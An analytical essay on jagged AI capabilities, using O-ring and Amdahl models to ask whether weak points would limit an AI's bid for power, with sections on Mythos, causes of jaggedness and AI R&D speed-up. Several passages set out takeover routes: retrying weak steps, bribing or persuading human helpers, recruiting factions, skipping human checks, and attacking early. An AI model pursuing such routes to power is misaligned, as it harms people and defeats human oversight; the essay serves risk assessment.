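The economist Michael Kremer gave this kind of reasoning a mathematical form. Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, took the name from the space shuttle Challenger, which had thousands of components and exploded because the cold made one of them, the rubber seals called O-rings, malfunction. In the model, a worker's skill *q* is the share of a product's full value that survives, on average, when that worker does one task. Leaving out machinery and other capital, the output of *n* workers doing *n* tasks is

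output = *n* × *B* × *q*₁ × *q*₂ × … × *qₙ*

where *B* is the output per worker if nobody makes a mistake. Because the skills multiply, one bad worker lowers the value of everyone else's work. Kremer also assumes that quantity cannot make up for quality, so two mediocre chefs don't add up to one good one.

The same multiplication applies to a plan in which every step has to succeed. Suppose a plan has five steps, and compare a jagged system A with an even rival:

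| | Steps 1 to 4 | Step 5 | Average | Plan succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 0.99 each | 0.20 | 0.83 | 19% |
| Rival | 0.80 each | 0.80 | 0.80 | 33% |

System A succeeds 99% of the time at four of the plan's five steps but only 20% of the time at the fifth, while its rival succeeds 80% of the time at each step. A has the higher average, but its plan succeeds less often (0.99⁴ × 0.2 ≈ 0.19, against 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). Making A perfect at its four strong steps would raise its plan's chance of success only from 19% to 20%. Raising its success rate at the weak step from 20% to 40% would double that chance to 38%, and A would overtake its rival once the rate at that step reached about 34%.

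In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb (2026) apply Kremer's model to jobs that AI partly automates. They criticize widely used indices that add up each task's exposure to AI, because adding treats the tasks as separate. When task qualities multiply, AI's effect on a job depends on where the bottlenecks are.

Recent work on economic growth uses a less extreme version of the argument, in which a strong task can make up for a weak one, but only to a limited degree. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, combine the outputs of different tasks, *Yᵢ*, like this:

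*Y* = [ sum of *Yᵢ*^((*σ*−1)/*σ*) ]^(*σ*/(*σ*−1))

Here *σ* measures how easily one task can substitute for another. When it is below 1, the formula behaves like a generalized mean with a negative exponent. With two tasks and *σ* = 0.5, it becomes 1 / (1/*Y*₁ + 1/*Y*₂). If both tasks produce 10 units, total output is 5. If AI makes the first task infinitely productive, total output rises only to 10, because the second task still produces 10 units.

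Charles Jones, a Stanford economist and co-author of that paper, estimates how such limits could affect the economic gains from AI. In one of his examples, reported in Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), AI replaces all cognitive labor, which makes up half of the economy's inputs, and total output rises by only 19%. In simulations by Jones and Tonetti, the growth rate reaches just 2.5% a year by 2075 if AI continues the historical pattern of automation. If the whole economy instead comes to resemble the computer industry, growth explodes around 2060, but only once machines have taken over the last weak links.

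These calculations are illustrative, and many AI researchers expect much faster change. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes most of the disagreement to how seriously economists take weak links. Strategic advantage depends on the size of the gains. A country whose output rose by 19% while its rivals stood still would be richer, but its gain would be far smaller than the thousandfold gains that Christiano considered insufficient for a small project.

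Mollick gives a smaller example in *The Shape of AI*. Researchers used GPT-4.1 to reproduce and update 12 Cochrane reviews, which combine many medical studies to establish the scientific consensus. The work took two days instead of about 12 work-years, and the model was more accurate than the human reviewers. But it couldn't open supplementary files or email authors for unpublished data. These two limits accounted for less than 1% of the errors but prevented full automation of the job.

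Some bottlenecks don't depend on an AI's abilities. Mollick points out that even if AI finds promising drugs ten times as fast, clinical trials still have to recruit patients and follow them over time. An AI that depended on a new drug or machine would have to wait for it to be tested, however good its ideas were.

### Getting around a weak step

In Kremer's formula, each step has one worker and one chance. If system A can make ten independent tries at its weak step, it has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.8¹⁰). Its whole plan then succeeds about 86% of the time, far more often than the evenly skilled rival's plan does in a single attempt.

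This works only if the tries are independent. If A always succeeds at the step in one situation out of five and always fails in the others, ten tries help no more than one, and the plan's chance of success stays at 19%.

The system also has to recognize when it has succeeded. If it produces ten designs for a machine and can't tell which one works, it has to pick one at random. Success is easier to recognize in proofs because a computer can check them. Trial and error is less suited to persuading a suspicious official, since a failed attempt may warn the official and everyone they talk to.

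Suppose each failure has some chance of alerting opponents who then stop the plan for good. Ten tries are worth much less:

| Chance that a failure ends the plan | Plan succeeds |
|---|---|
| 0% | 86% |
| 10% | 66% |
| 30% | 44% |
| 50% | 32% |

At 50%, system A falls back to roughly the rival's level.

The position of the weak step matters too. Kremer describes a version of the model in which workers do the tasks in order and can catch mistakes before wasting more effort. For example, one of Rembrandt's assistants prepared the canvas, another painted most of the figure, and Rembrandt added the face and hands only if the rest was acceptable. The best workers do the last steps because a mistake there ruins more finished work. If each of A's steps takes one unit of effort and the weak step comes first, A needs an average of five tries at it and then four more steps, or about nine units in all.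 If the weak step comes last and each failure destroys the earlier work, A has to do all five steps about five times, which takes about 25 units.

A system can also hand its weak step to someone else. In the example, the even rival succeeds at that step 80% of the time, so handing it over raises the plan's chance of success from A's 19% to 77%. The rival working alone would succeed 33% of the time. *On Jaggedness* (Coey, 2026) generalizes this to cases where dividing the work takes little effort. Each task goes to whoever does it better, so output is the product of the higher skill level on each task.

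Coey adds that some jobs can't be divided so neatly. If the weak step is tied to one of A's strong steps, the person has to do both, and the chance of success falls to 62% (0.99³ × 0.8²). Demirer, Horton and Immorlica (2026) find in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* that a company may minimize costs by leaving a step to AI even though people do it better, because the step belongs to a chain of steps that AI carries out together.

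Delegation can also improve the step itself. In Gans and Goldfarb's model, a worker has a fixed amount of time and can spend more of it on the remaining tasks once machines do the others. If that extra time raised the person's success rate from 80% to 90%, the plan would succeed 86% of the time.

In a struggle for power, the helper may refuse. If the helper has an even chance of agreeing and nobody can replace them, the 77% falls to 38%. The reading group disagreed about how much this would limit an AI. One participant cited the Spanish conquerors Cortés and Pizarro, who defeated empires of millions with a few hundred men each. Others replied that disease and large numbers of local rebels had helped them. A later commenter answered that an AI could also recruit human factions, for instance by advising one side in a war.

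Even when a system gets past every weak step, the slow ones limit its speed. Amdahl's law, which comes from computing, says how much. If a fraction *p* of the work becomes *s* times faster and the rest doesn't change, then

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

If AI does 90% of the work a hundred times faster, the whole job becomes only about nine times faster (1/0.109 ≈ 9.2). A 100-day project shrinks to 10.9 days, ten of which go to the 10% of the work that AI doesn't speed up. Making AI infinitely fast would save only another 0.9 days.

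*Augment Engineering* (2026) applies the law to professional work in which people check what passes from one AI tool to the next, and treats that checking as a part of the work that automation can't remove. But people require these checks as a matter of policy, and an AI acting against its developers could skip them. Even with the slow part included, a system that finishes in 11 days has a large lead over a rival that takes 100 days.

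### Questions to ask about each weak point

Before counting a weakness as a limit on strategic advantage, an evaluator should ask four questions in order. The first is whether the goal requires the weak ability or another plan would avoid it. If no plan avoids it, the second is whether the system can retry without losing much and recognize when it has succeeded. The third is whether it can hire, bribe or persuade someone else to do that step. The last is whether an opponent can force the system to rely on the weak ability anyway, because that can overturn the earlier answers.

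Here are rough answers for four of the weaknesses that came up earlier:

| Weak point | Would a bid for power need it? | Way around it | Can an opponent force it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inaccurate mouse clicks | Seldom | Control the software through code | Sometimes, by leaving only the screen to work with |
| No lasting memory | Yes, for plans that take months | Written records, up to a point | Yes, by drawing out the contest |
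| Physical work | Yes, to keep power plants and computers running | Pay people to do it | Yes, if people refuse to work |
| Failing to notice that its work is dull or bloated | Probably not often | Ask outside editors | Hardly |

The last column can matter more than the rest. Suppose system A ordinarily needs its weak step in only one plan out of ten, and only its four strong steps in the other nine. It would then succeed about 88% of the time. An opponent who can make the weak step necessary every time would cut that to 19%. Similarly, the attacker in Go steered KataGo into positions with a ring of stones.

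Opponents can also stop an AI from using its strengths. The group discussed an AI so good at trading that it acquires much of the world's wealth. One participant doubted this would work, because governments would sooner shut the stock markets, or require traders to turn up in person, than let a single trader dominate. Another thought an AI running a shipping business would be more worrying because it would know how to act in the physical world.

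Anyone judging this also has to guess what resources an opponent would have at the time. In 2014, Christiano thought a sophisticated AI might do reasonably well in an all-out conflict because the world was completely unprepared, but he expected the world to be better prepared before human-level AI looked plausible.

### Doing damage and holding power

An AI could kill millions of people without being able to control the rest. *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”* (Sotala, 2018) introduces the term "major strategic advantage" for an advantage large enough to pose a catastrophic risk to human society, meaning serious global harm with ten million or more deaths. Sotala argues that a system might gain this advantage through a few "crucial capabilities", such as biological warfare, cyberwarfare or social manipulation, while remaining unimpressive at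 other things. How capable the system would need to be depends on the defenses. A person of ordinary intelligence could start a world war if they had authority over a nuclear arsenal.

Sotala argues that a dangerous system wouldn't need to be superhuman in every dimension of intelligence, "just the ones we care about". This is a reply to the common objection that superintelligence is nothing to worry about because intelligence has many dimensions.

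Weak links widen the gap between harm and control. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, argues that they slow down the benefits of AI but may speed up its risks, because production requires every link to work, while breaking just one can do great damage. Jones's example is a person who misuses an AI with superhuman programming skills to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory.

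Coey points out that best-case performance matters more when one success is enough, and worst-case performance matters more when one failure can be catastrophic. An attacker with a 5% chance of success on each of 100 independent tries has a 99.4% chance of succeeding at least once. But a ruler with a 95% chance of defeating each of 100 independent challenges has only a 0.6% chance of defeating them all. Real attempts aren't independent, since defenders learn from attacks and rulers learn from revolts, but a ruler still has to perform reliably against challenges that other people choose.

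Morris and colleagues are less convinced that one peak is enough for a catastrophe. They write that planning a biological attack or exploiting a computer system usually takes a combination of reasoning, coding and specialist knowledge, not a single narrow skill. They therefore see both a rising floor and a rising peak as warning signs. A system with a very low floor is less likely to have a large effect on society, even if it is brilliant at mathematics, because such an effect probably requires some minimum of memory or planning.

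These positions are compatible when people are involved. A person who wants to cause harm may already have the patience, money and practical sense that a system lacks, so a single peak in the system's capabilities could supply what that person is missing. A system acting alone would have to do every part itself or trick people into helping.

The DeepMind paper finds that jaggedness could make AI more dangerous or less. A system with superhuman skill in one field but little awareness of context could have what the paper calls the "Golem Problem", after the clay servant of Jewish legend. It might pursue a narrow objective without anticipating the consequences, which raises the risk of accidents and misuse. But a very jagged system may be a specialist that can't carry out a complicated plan across several fields without human help. That would make it less likely to escape human control than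 a system that is good at everything. Morris and colleagues don't decide which effect is larger, but call for experiments.

Coey suggests that the accidents may be hard to prevent partly because human institutions can handle people's uneven abilities but were not designed for an AI that explains biological weapons well and judges moral intent badly.

Anyone who starts worrying only when the last weakness disappears would also start too late. A very jagged system's average and best abilities will be far beyond people's by the time its worst ability reaches human level, so Coey calls worst-case performance a lagging indicator. System A could become dangerous at its four strong steps long before the fifth reached 80%.

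An AI might also attempt a takeover before it has a decisive advantage. Sotala describes two systems that could each take over the world if they prepared for long enough. Waiting gives the other system a chance to move first, so either might act despite poor odds because it expects them to get worse. Even if a weak point makes a complete takeover unlikely, an attempt could still kill many people.

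### One peak that changed a release: Claude Mythos Preview

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual skill at finding software flaws and turning them into working attacks. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* describes how the company limited access to a few major technology companies through a program called Project Glasswing. The program, worth more than $100 million, was meant to let them secure critical software before others had such a model. The model's ability in this one field was enough to change the release, so Anthropic didn't have to decide whether Mythos was superhuman overall.

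Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (Chauvin, Barry and colleagues, 2026) found a large and real jump in Mythos Preview's ability to develop exploits, the programs that take advantage of a flaw, despite skeptics' suspicion that the company was exaggerating. Although OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos on a range of cybersecurity benchmarks, Mythos was well ahead of it at developing exploits, and about seven months ahead of the trend. Project Glasswing reported a surge in flaws found in the real world, but spending on the search had surged too, so it was unclear whether Mythos was much better at finding them.

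Mythos also had weak points close to its greatest strength. According to Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026), the security company XBOW said Mythos was less powerful at validating exploits, could be too literal, and sometimes overstated the practical importance of its findings. Palo Alto Networks, which used Mythos and two other models, initially had a false-alarm rate of about 30%. The lead developer of curl, a widely used open-source program for transferring data, reported that Mythos found one minor bug in it and raised several false alarms.

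False alarms limit how much Mythos can improve software security more than they limit the damage an attacker could do with it. Suppose it produces 100 reports of software flaws, of which 30 are false. Defenders have to check all 100 and repair the 70 real flaws, so human reviewers can become the bottleneck. An attacker could ignore most of the reports, because one serious, exploitable flaw may be enough.

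None of this amounted to a decisive strategic advantage. Seven months is a short lead, and Anthropic's rivals were catching up. By late June, the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States and four other English-speaking countries, were warning that AI was making cyberattacks faster and larger. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, takes the warning to mean that the agencies no longer thought it possible to keep such capabilities from malicious actors. As a dangerous ability spreads, it becomes harder for any one group to dominate with it, but more groups can use it to cause harm.

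### Capability is not power

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish an AI's capability from its power, which is its ability to change its environment, and argue that more capability doesn't automatically bring more power. People can keep a capable system from becoming powerful by restricting what it can access and monitoring what it does. A mediocre official with authority over nuclear weapons is far more powerful than a brilliant strategist who lacks the money, allies and outside connections to carry out a strategy.

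*Superintelligence 8* quotes a review of Bostrom's book by the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who raised a related doubt. Bostrom argued that a fairly small increase in brain size and complexity gave humans enormous power over other animals. Davis replied that much larger increases earlier in evolution had no such effect. An AI might therefore far surpass people in intelligence without controlling their lives, just as an elephant has a far bigger brain than a mouse but no control over the mouse's life.

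The best reply is that people may give an AI power themselves. Sotala lists reasons they might release an AI or put it in charge of a company, including competition, ideology and misplaced confidence that it is safe. The AI might not even need formal authority, because managers might not dare to ignore an adviser that had never been wrong. The company's employees, money and legal standing would then make up for most of the AI's weak points. Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction still holds, but the safety it offers depends on people continuing to withhold access when granting it would be profitable.

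People have weak points too, and an AI needs only to do better than its actual opponents. Suppose a human alliance is as good as system A at four steps of its own plan to stay in control but has only a 15% chance at the fifth, getting its governments to agree in time. Its plan has a 14% chance of success, compared with 19% for A's. If the two outcomes are independent, both plans fail in 69% of cases, so A is more likely to succeed but is far from having a decisive advantage. The alliance would also gain most by working on its weakest step. Raising its chance of agreement to 50% would raise its plan's chance of success to 48%.

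## Judging how long the weak points will last

A weak point that keeps a system from gaining power protects people only until a developer removes it. Some weak points disappear with the next model, such as confusion over whether 9.11 or 9.9 is bigger. Others last longer, and the Go program KataGo still had trouble with ring-shaped groups of stones after several attempted fixes. How long a weak point lasts depends mostly on its cause.

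### Proposed causes and what they predict

Much of AI's recent progress in mathematics and coding comes from reinforcement learning, which works best when a computer can check the answers. Karpathy and Helen Toner, who works at a policy research center at Georgetown University, both trace jaggedness partly to this. Toner, in *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, contrasts code with business strategy, where it can take years to find out what worked. Planning a child's summer around camps of different lengths and friends' plans is also hard to score automatically, though it isn't intellectually demanding. If this explanation is right, a weak point should shrink soon after someone builds a reliable automatic grader for it, but should last where experts disagree about what a good answer is.

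Models also lack context that nobody has written down. A user can give a model all of a program's source code, because it is text. But a colleague of Toner's who manages the center's finances has to know how to use several awkward web portals, which guidance is out of date, and whom to ask for an exception. A more intelligent model wouldn't know these things either, so this weakness should persist across new releases. It should also differ between workplaces. A tester can check for it by writing down the missing context for a few tasks and giving it to the system. If the system then does those tasks well, its earlier failures came from a lack of information rather than a lack of ability.

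An army or a company that deals with the public has opponents who try to trick its AI, while scientists who use AI in their own research do not. Toner expects models to become harder to trick, but at any given time they will be much more useful where nobody is trying to trick them. Weak points that let opponents trick a model will probably return in new forms, because each repair gives opponents a reason to look for another way in.

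AI's limits in physical work can also hold it back at tasks that look purely mental. Toner's husband, a chemist, builds parts in a machine shop, works out why they don't quite fit the purpose, and builds new ones. An experienced colleague could advise him over a video call, so some definitions would count giving that advice as a "cognitive" task. Toner doubts that a system without hands-on experience would give good advice. Some materials research is already automated, because machines can mix powders or liquids and measure the result. These weak points should therefore shrink as fast as robotics improves, and sooner in some laboratories than in others.

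Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026), in *Cognitive Dark Matter*, attribute models' weak points to gaps in their training data. Models learn from what people wrote and did, which rarely shows how people noticed a mistake or decided to change their approach. Mineault and colleagues asked leading models of late 2025 to build an app for practicing chess endgames. The models wrote hundreds of lines of working code, including a board with movable pieces, but often filled it with impossible positions. The app already used a chess library that could have caught the errors. The researchers think a new model may fix this example, but that the underlying failure to monitor one's own work will be harder to remove without new kinds of data, such as recordings of people thinking aloud.

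### Training effort as a limited budget

Shu and Wei (2026), in *Artificial Jagged Intelligence as Uneven Optimization Energy Allocation*, offer a mathematical account. Training changes a model in many small steps, and each step improves some abilities more than others. If *Wᵢ* is the amount of this effort that goes to ability *i*, the amounts add up to a fixed budget *B*:

*W*₁ + *W*₂ + … + *Wₘ* = *B*

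Suppose the budget is 100 units and each unit adds one point to an ability. If four abilities get 25 units each, they all gain 25 points. If mathematics gets 70 units and the other three get 10 each, mathematics gains 60 points more than each of the others. Doubling the budget without changing the shares raises the gains to 140 and 20. The weak abilities improve faster than before, but the gap grows from 60 points to 120.

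Shu and Wei therefore predict that larger models with the same training goal will stay jagged. A neglected ability can catch up if developers train for it directly, or if training on something else also improves it, an effect they call positive coupling. If every point gained in mathematics also added half a point to planning, planning would gain 45 points from the original budget instead of 10.

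Shu and Wei's theory has not yet been tested in experiments, and its main theorem is stated too strongly. Their assumptions allow effort to be more productive at some stages of training than at others, so uneven effort doesn't guarantee uneven gains. For example, if one ability gets two units of effort when each unit adds one point, and another gets one unit when a unit adds two points, both gain two points. Their measure of jaggedness also compares a model's gains with each other, not with people's abilities, so it would be high even if a very weak ability were catching up.

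### Two small models with known training data

A researcher can know everything a small model learned from. Bhatia (2026), in *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI’s Abilities*, trained a language model from scratch on the 15 puzzle, in which the player slides numbered tiles around a four-by-four grid until they are in order. An algorithm solved a million randomly scrambled boards, and the model learned to predict the algorithm's moves.

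The model then solved 2,998 of 3,000 new boards, nearly always with the same moves as the algorithm. But it failed when Bhatia gave it a board that was one move from the solution, and also on a board that was already solved, where it only had to end the game. It assigned its first wrong moves a probability of more than 97%.

Only about one random board in three million is within 20 moves of the solution, so a training set of a million boards would probably contain none. Every training solution passed through a board one move from the end, but as the last step of a long solution rather than as the starting board. A developer could probably repair the weakness by adding easy starting boards to the training data. Large models learn from far more varied data, so the puzzle shows how such a gap can arise but not how many gaps large models have.

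*Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?*, the study of small networks mentioned in the first section, found failures that were harder to repair. Each network saw a series of boards with a low, middle or high total in one slot. A high board turned a hidden switch on, a low one turned it off, and a middle one left it alone. The switch set the odds for the next board:

| Switch | Low | Middle | High |
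|---|---|---|---|
| Off | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| On | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |

To predict the odds, a network had to calculate the total and remember the switch's position. On ordinary series, the average error was less than one-thirtieth of the study's limit. The researcher then built series in which one low or high board came before up to eight middle ones. On the worst of these, the networks' odds were off by about 0.25, as much as if they had remembered the wrong switch position. A predictor that ignored every earlier board would have been off by at most 0.19.

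The probability of eight middle boards in a row is (1/4)⁸, or about one in 65,500, so mistakes on such long runs barely affect an average. Later networks were also trained on long runs and made smaller errors on them, but none of the nine networks passed all of the study's tests.

More training could also destroy an ability. Three networks at first calculated the totals correctly in all 1,555 test cases. After one more training step that rewarded only prediction, they got 393, 5 and 518 right. A gentler setting preserved most of the ability. These networks had only about 40,000 adjustable numbers and learned one family of tasks, so the same may not happen in large models. The result is still a good reason to retest an updated model on tasks the old version could do.

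### Whether the unevenness will continue

Toner expects AI to keep improving and thinks it may also keep failing in important ways. This view is compatible with AI eventually surpassing people at everything, and with great disruption before then. Toner compares the process to mixing hot and cold fluids, where the temperature evens out in the end but the flow can be turbulent for a long time.

The order in which abilities arrive can therefore matter even if the end point is the same. Suppose AI will eventually be excellent at both breaking into software and repairing it. If repair comes two years later, attackers have a two-year advantage that they may never have if repair comes first. Toner concludes that people should push ahead now with AI for cyberdefense, biodefense and safety research, instead of waiting for it to come from general progress.

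Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind also think jaggedness will probably last. They suggest that more varied data in early training might make a model smoother, while reinforcement learning on checkable answers might make it more jagged. But they accept that a sufficiently advanced system could teach itself whatever it does badly, which would make jaggedness temporary. The fall in Gemini's jaggedness index is consistent with either view.

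Others expect automated AI research to close the gaps. Toner's clearest example is a chart by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. It labels GPT-2 a preschooler, GPT-3 an elementary schooler and GPT-4 a smart high schooler, then extends the line to an automated AI researcher. *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, describes AI systems that take over AI research and soon far surpass people. If every weakness is a research problem, a system that is good enough at research can solve it, and many copies can work on it at once.

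This argument is strongest for weak points that come from a lack of data or training effort, because an automated researcher could supply both. It is weaker where the cause lies outside the laboratory. Even a brilliant automated researcher couldn't learn a university's unwritten rules without access to its staff, or find out within a month whether a ten-year strategy works.

### Evidence from Anthropic and Google DeepMind

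The best evidence on whether AI already speeds up AI research is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent 11 weeks reviewing internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the figures, which use Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index:

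| Analysis | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analyzing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If that is right, then without AI's help Anthropic would have progressed about 1.2 times as fast as before (1 + 0.2 × 0.9). *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

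The exact speed is uncertain. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR says much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. The "twice as fast" estimate also relies on the distances between index scores, which depend on the index's formula.

Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress in October 2026, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company's internal capability index rose at a steady rate. Thomas Kwa points out in an analysis of Anthropic's figures that faster coding can raise output only so far if the rest of the work is a bottleneck.

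A month later, however, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement (AI helping to build its successors) a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Both statements could be true, because AI could bring forward release dates without changing the yearly trend. The October report is stronger evidence about the trend because it relies on a measured index.

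The earlier speed-up that came with reasoning models didn't need automated research. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found strong evidence of it in three of four measures: the general index, METR's time horizons and a set of math tests. Reasoning models showed a one-time jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. The three measures mostly cover work that a computer can check.

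Faster research could make AI more jagged. Suppose a system gains 10 points a year on checkable tasks and 4 on judgment, so the gap grows by 6 points a year. If research on checkable tasks alone becomes 1.9 times as fast, the yearly gains become 19 and 4, and the gap grows by 15 points a year.

### Whether the gains carry over

METR has begun to test harder-to-check work directly. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) evaluated public models on abilities that matter for AI research. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities kept improving exponentially, but models did worse on tasks requiring judgment than on coding. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than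 people at scoring philosophical arguments.

The failure at designing evaluations is a reason to doubt that AI will remove its own weaknesses. A system that can't design a useful test will have trouble finding out what it does badly, or whether a repair worked. People can still design the tests, but then the weak abilities will improve only as fast as people can work. The result would be easier to interpret if it were compared with how many human proposals METR's staff consider useful. One round of tests also can't show how quickly the weakness is shrinking.

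A tester can estimate carry-over from several generations of models. Suppose three successive models have z-scores of +1, +2 and +3 on checkable tasks, and −1.5, −1.2 and −0.9 on judgment. Judgment improved by 0.6 while performance on checkable tasks improved by 2, a ratio of 0.3. At that rate, judgment would reach the human average after three more models, when the score on checkable tasks would be +6. The ratio doesn't show that one improvement caused the other, since the developer may have trained judgment separately.

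### Following a weak point across generations

To tell whether a weakness has been fixed or only patched, testers need new questions for each generation of models, because the old questions may be in the training data. New questions of the same kind show whether the ability has improved. A new search for weak points, with the same time and computing budget as the first, shows whether the weakness has moved elsewhere. People should also answer the new questions, to check whether they are harder than the old ones.

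Here are invented failure rates for three weak points that look equally well repaired on the original questions:

| | Original questions, old model | Original questions, new model | Fresh questions, new model | New search, new model | People on the new questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting objects | 60% | 2% | 55% | 60% | 3% |
| Negotiating | 60% | 2% | 4% | 50% | 5% |
| Reading charts | 60% | 2% | 4% | 5% | 5% |

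The new model has learned the old counting questions but still can't count reliably. It negotiates well in the situations where the old model failed, but the search found others where it does badly. Its weakness at reading charts seems to be gone, though the search may have missed cases. Detecting small differences between models takes large samples, about 550 questions per model to reliably distinguish a 4% failure rate from 8%.

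A rising headline score can also hide a weakness that stays the same. Mineault and colleagues divide the length of task a model completes 80% of the time by the length it completes 50% of the time. If the risk of a fatal mistake were the same in every minute of work, this ratio would be about 0.3. The ratio has stayed at about 0.2 from GPT-4 to Claude Mythos, even though the 50% length grew 240-fold, from 4 minutes to 16 hours. For people it is 0.04, which means their chance of success falls more slowly than a model's as tasks get longer.

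By METR's formula, a model with a ratio of 0.2 would complete about 12% of tasks ten times longer than those it completes half the time, while people with a ratio of 0.04 would complete about 27% of tasks ten times longer than those they complete half the time. Part of this difference may arise because combining the results of skilled and unskilled people also flattens the curve. But a pattern that hardly changes over several generations of models is better evidence of a lasting weakness than any single wrong answer.

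The likely cause helps a judge decide what to watch for:

| Cause | What could remove the weak point | Sign that it will last |
|---|---|---|
| No automatic check | A reliable grader | Experts disagree, or results take years |
| Unwritten context | Better records, or experience on the job | Every workplace needs its own fix |
| Opponents | Defenses that hold against new attackers | Each repair leads to a new attack |
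| Physical work | Better robots and sensors | The task depends on hands-on experience |
| Little data or training effort | More examples, or training for that ability | Several generations improve elsewhere but not here |

Every verdict should include its date, the model version and the harness. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, specifies that it covers the models Anthropic had on July 15. If time horizons double every four months, as METR earlier estimated, they grow eightfold in a year, so a verdict on coding can be out of date within months. A verdict on laboratory work may last longer, but the tester should still repeat the test when a new model or robot comes out.
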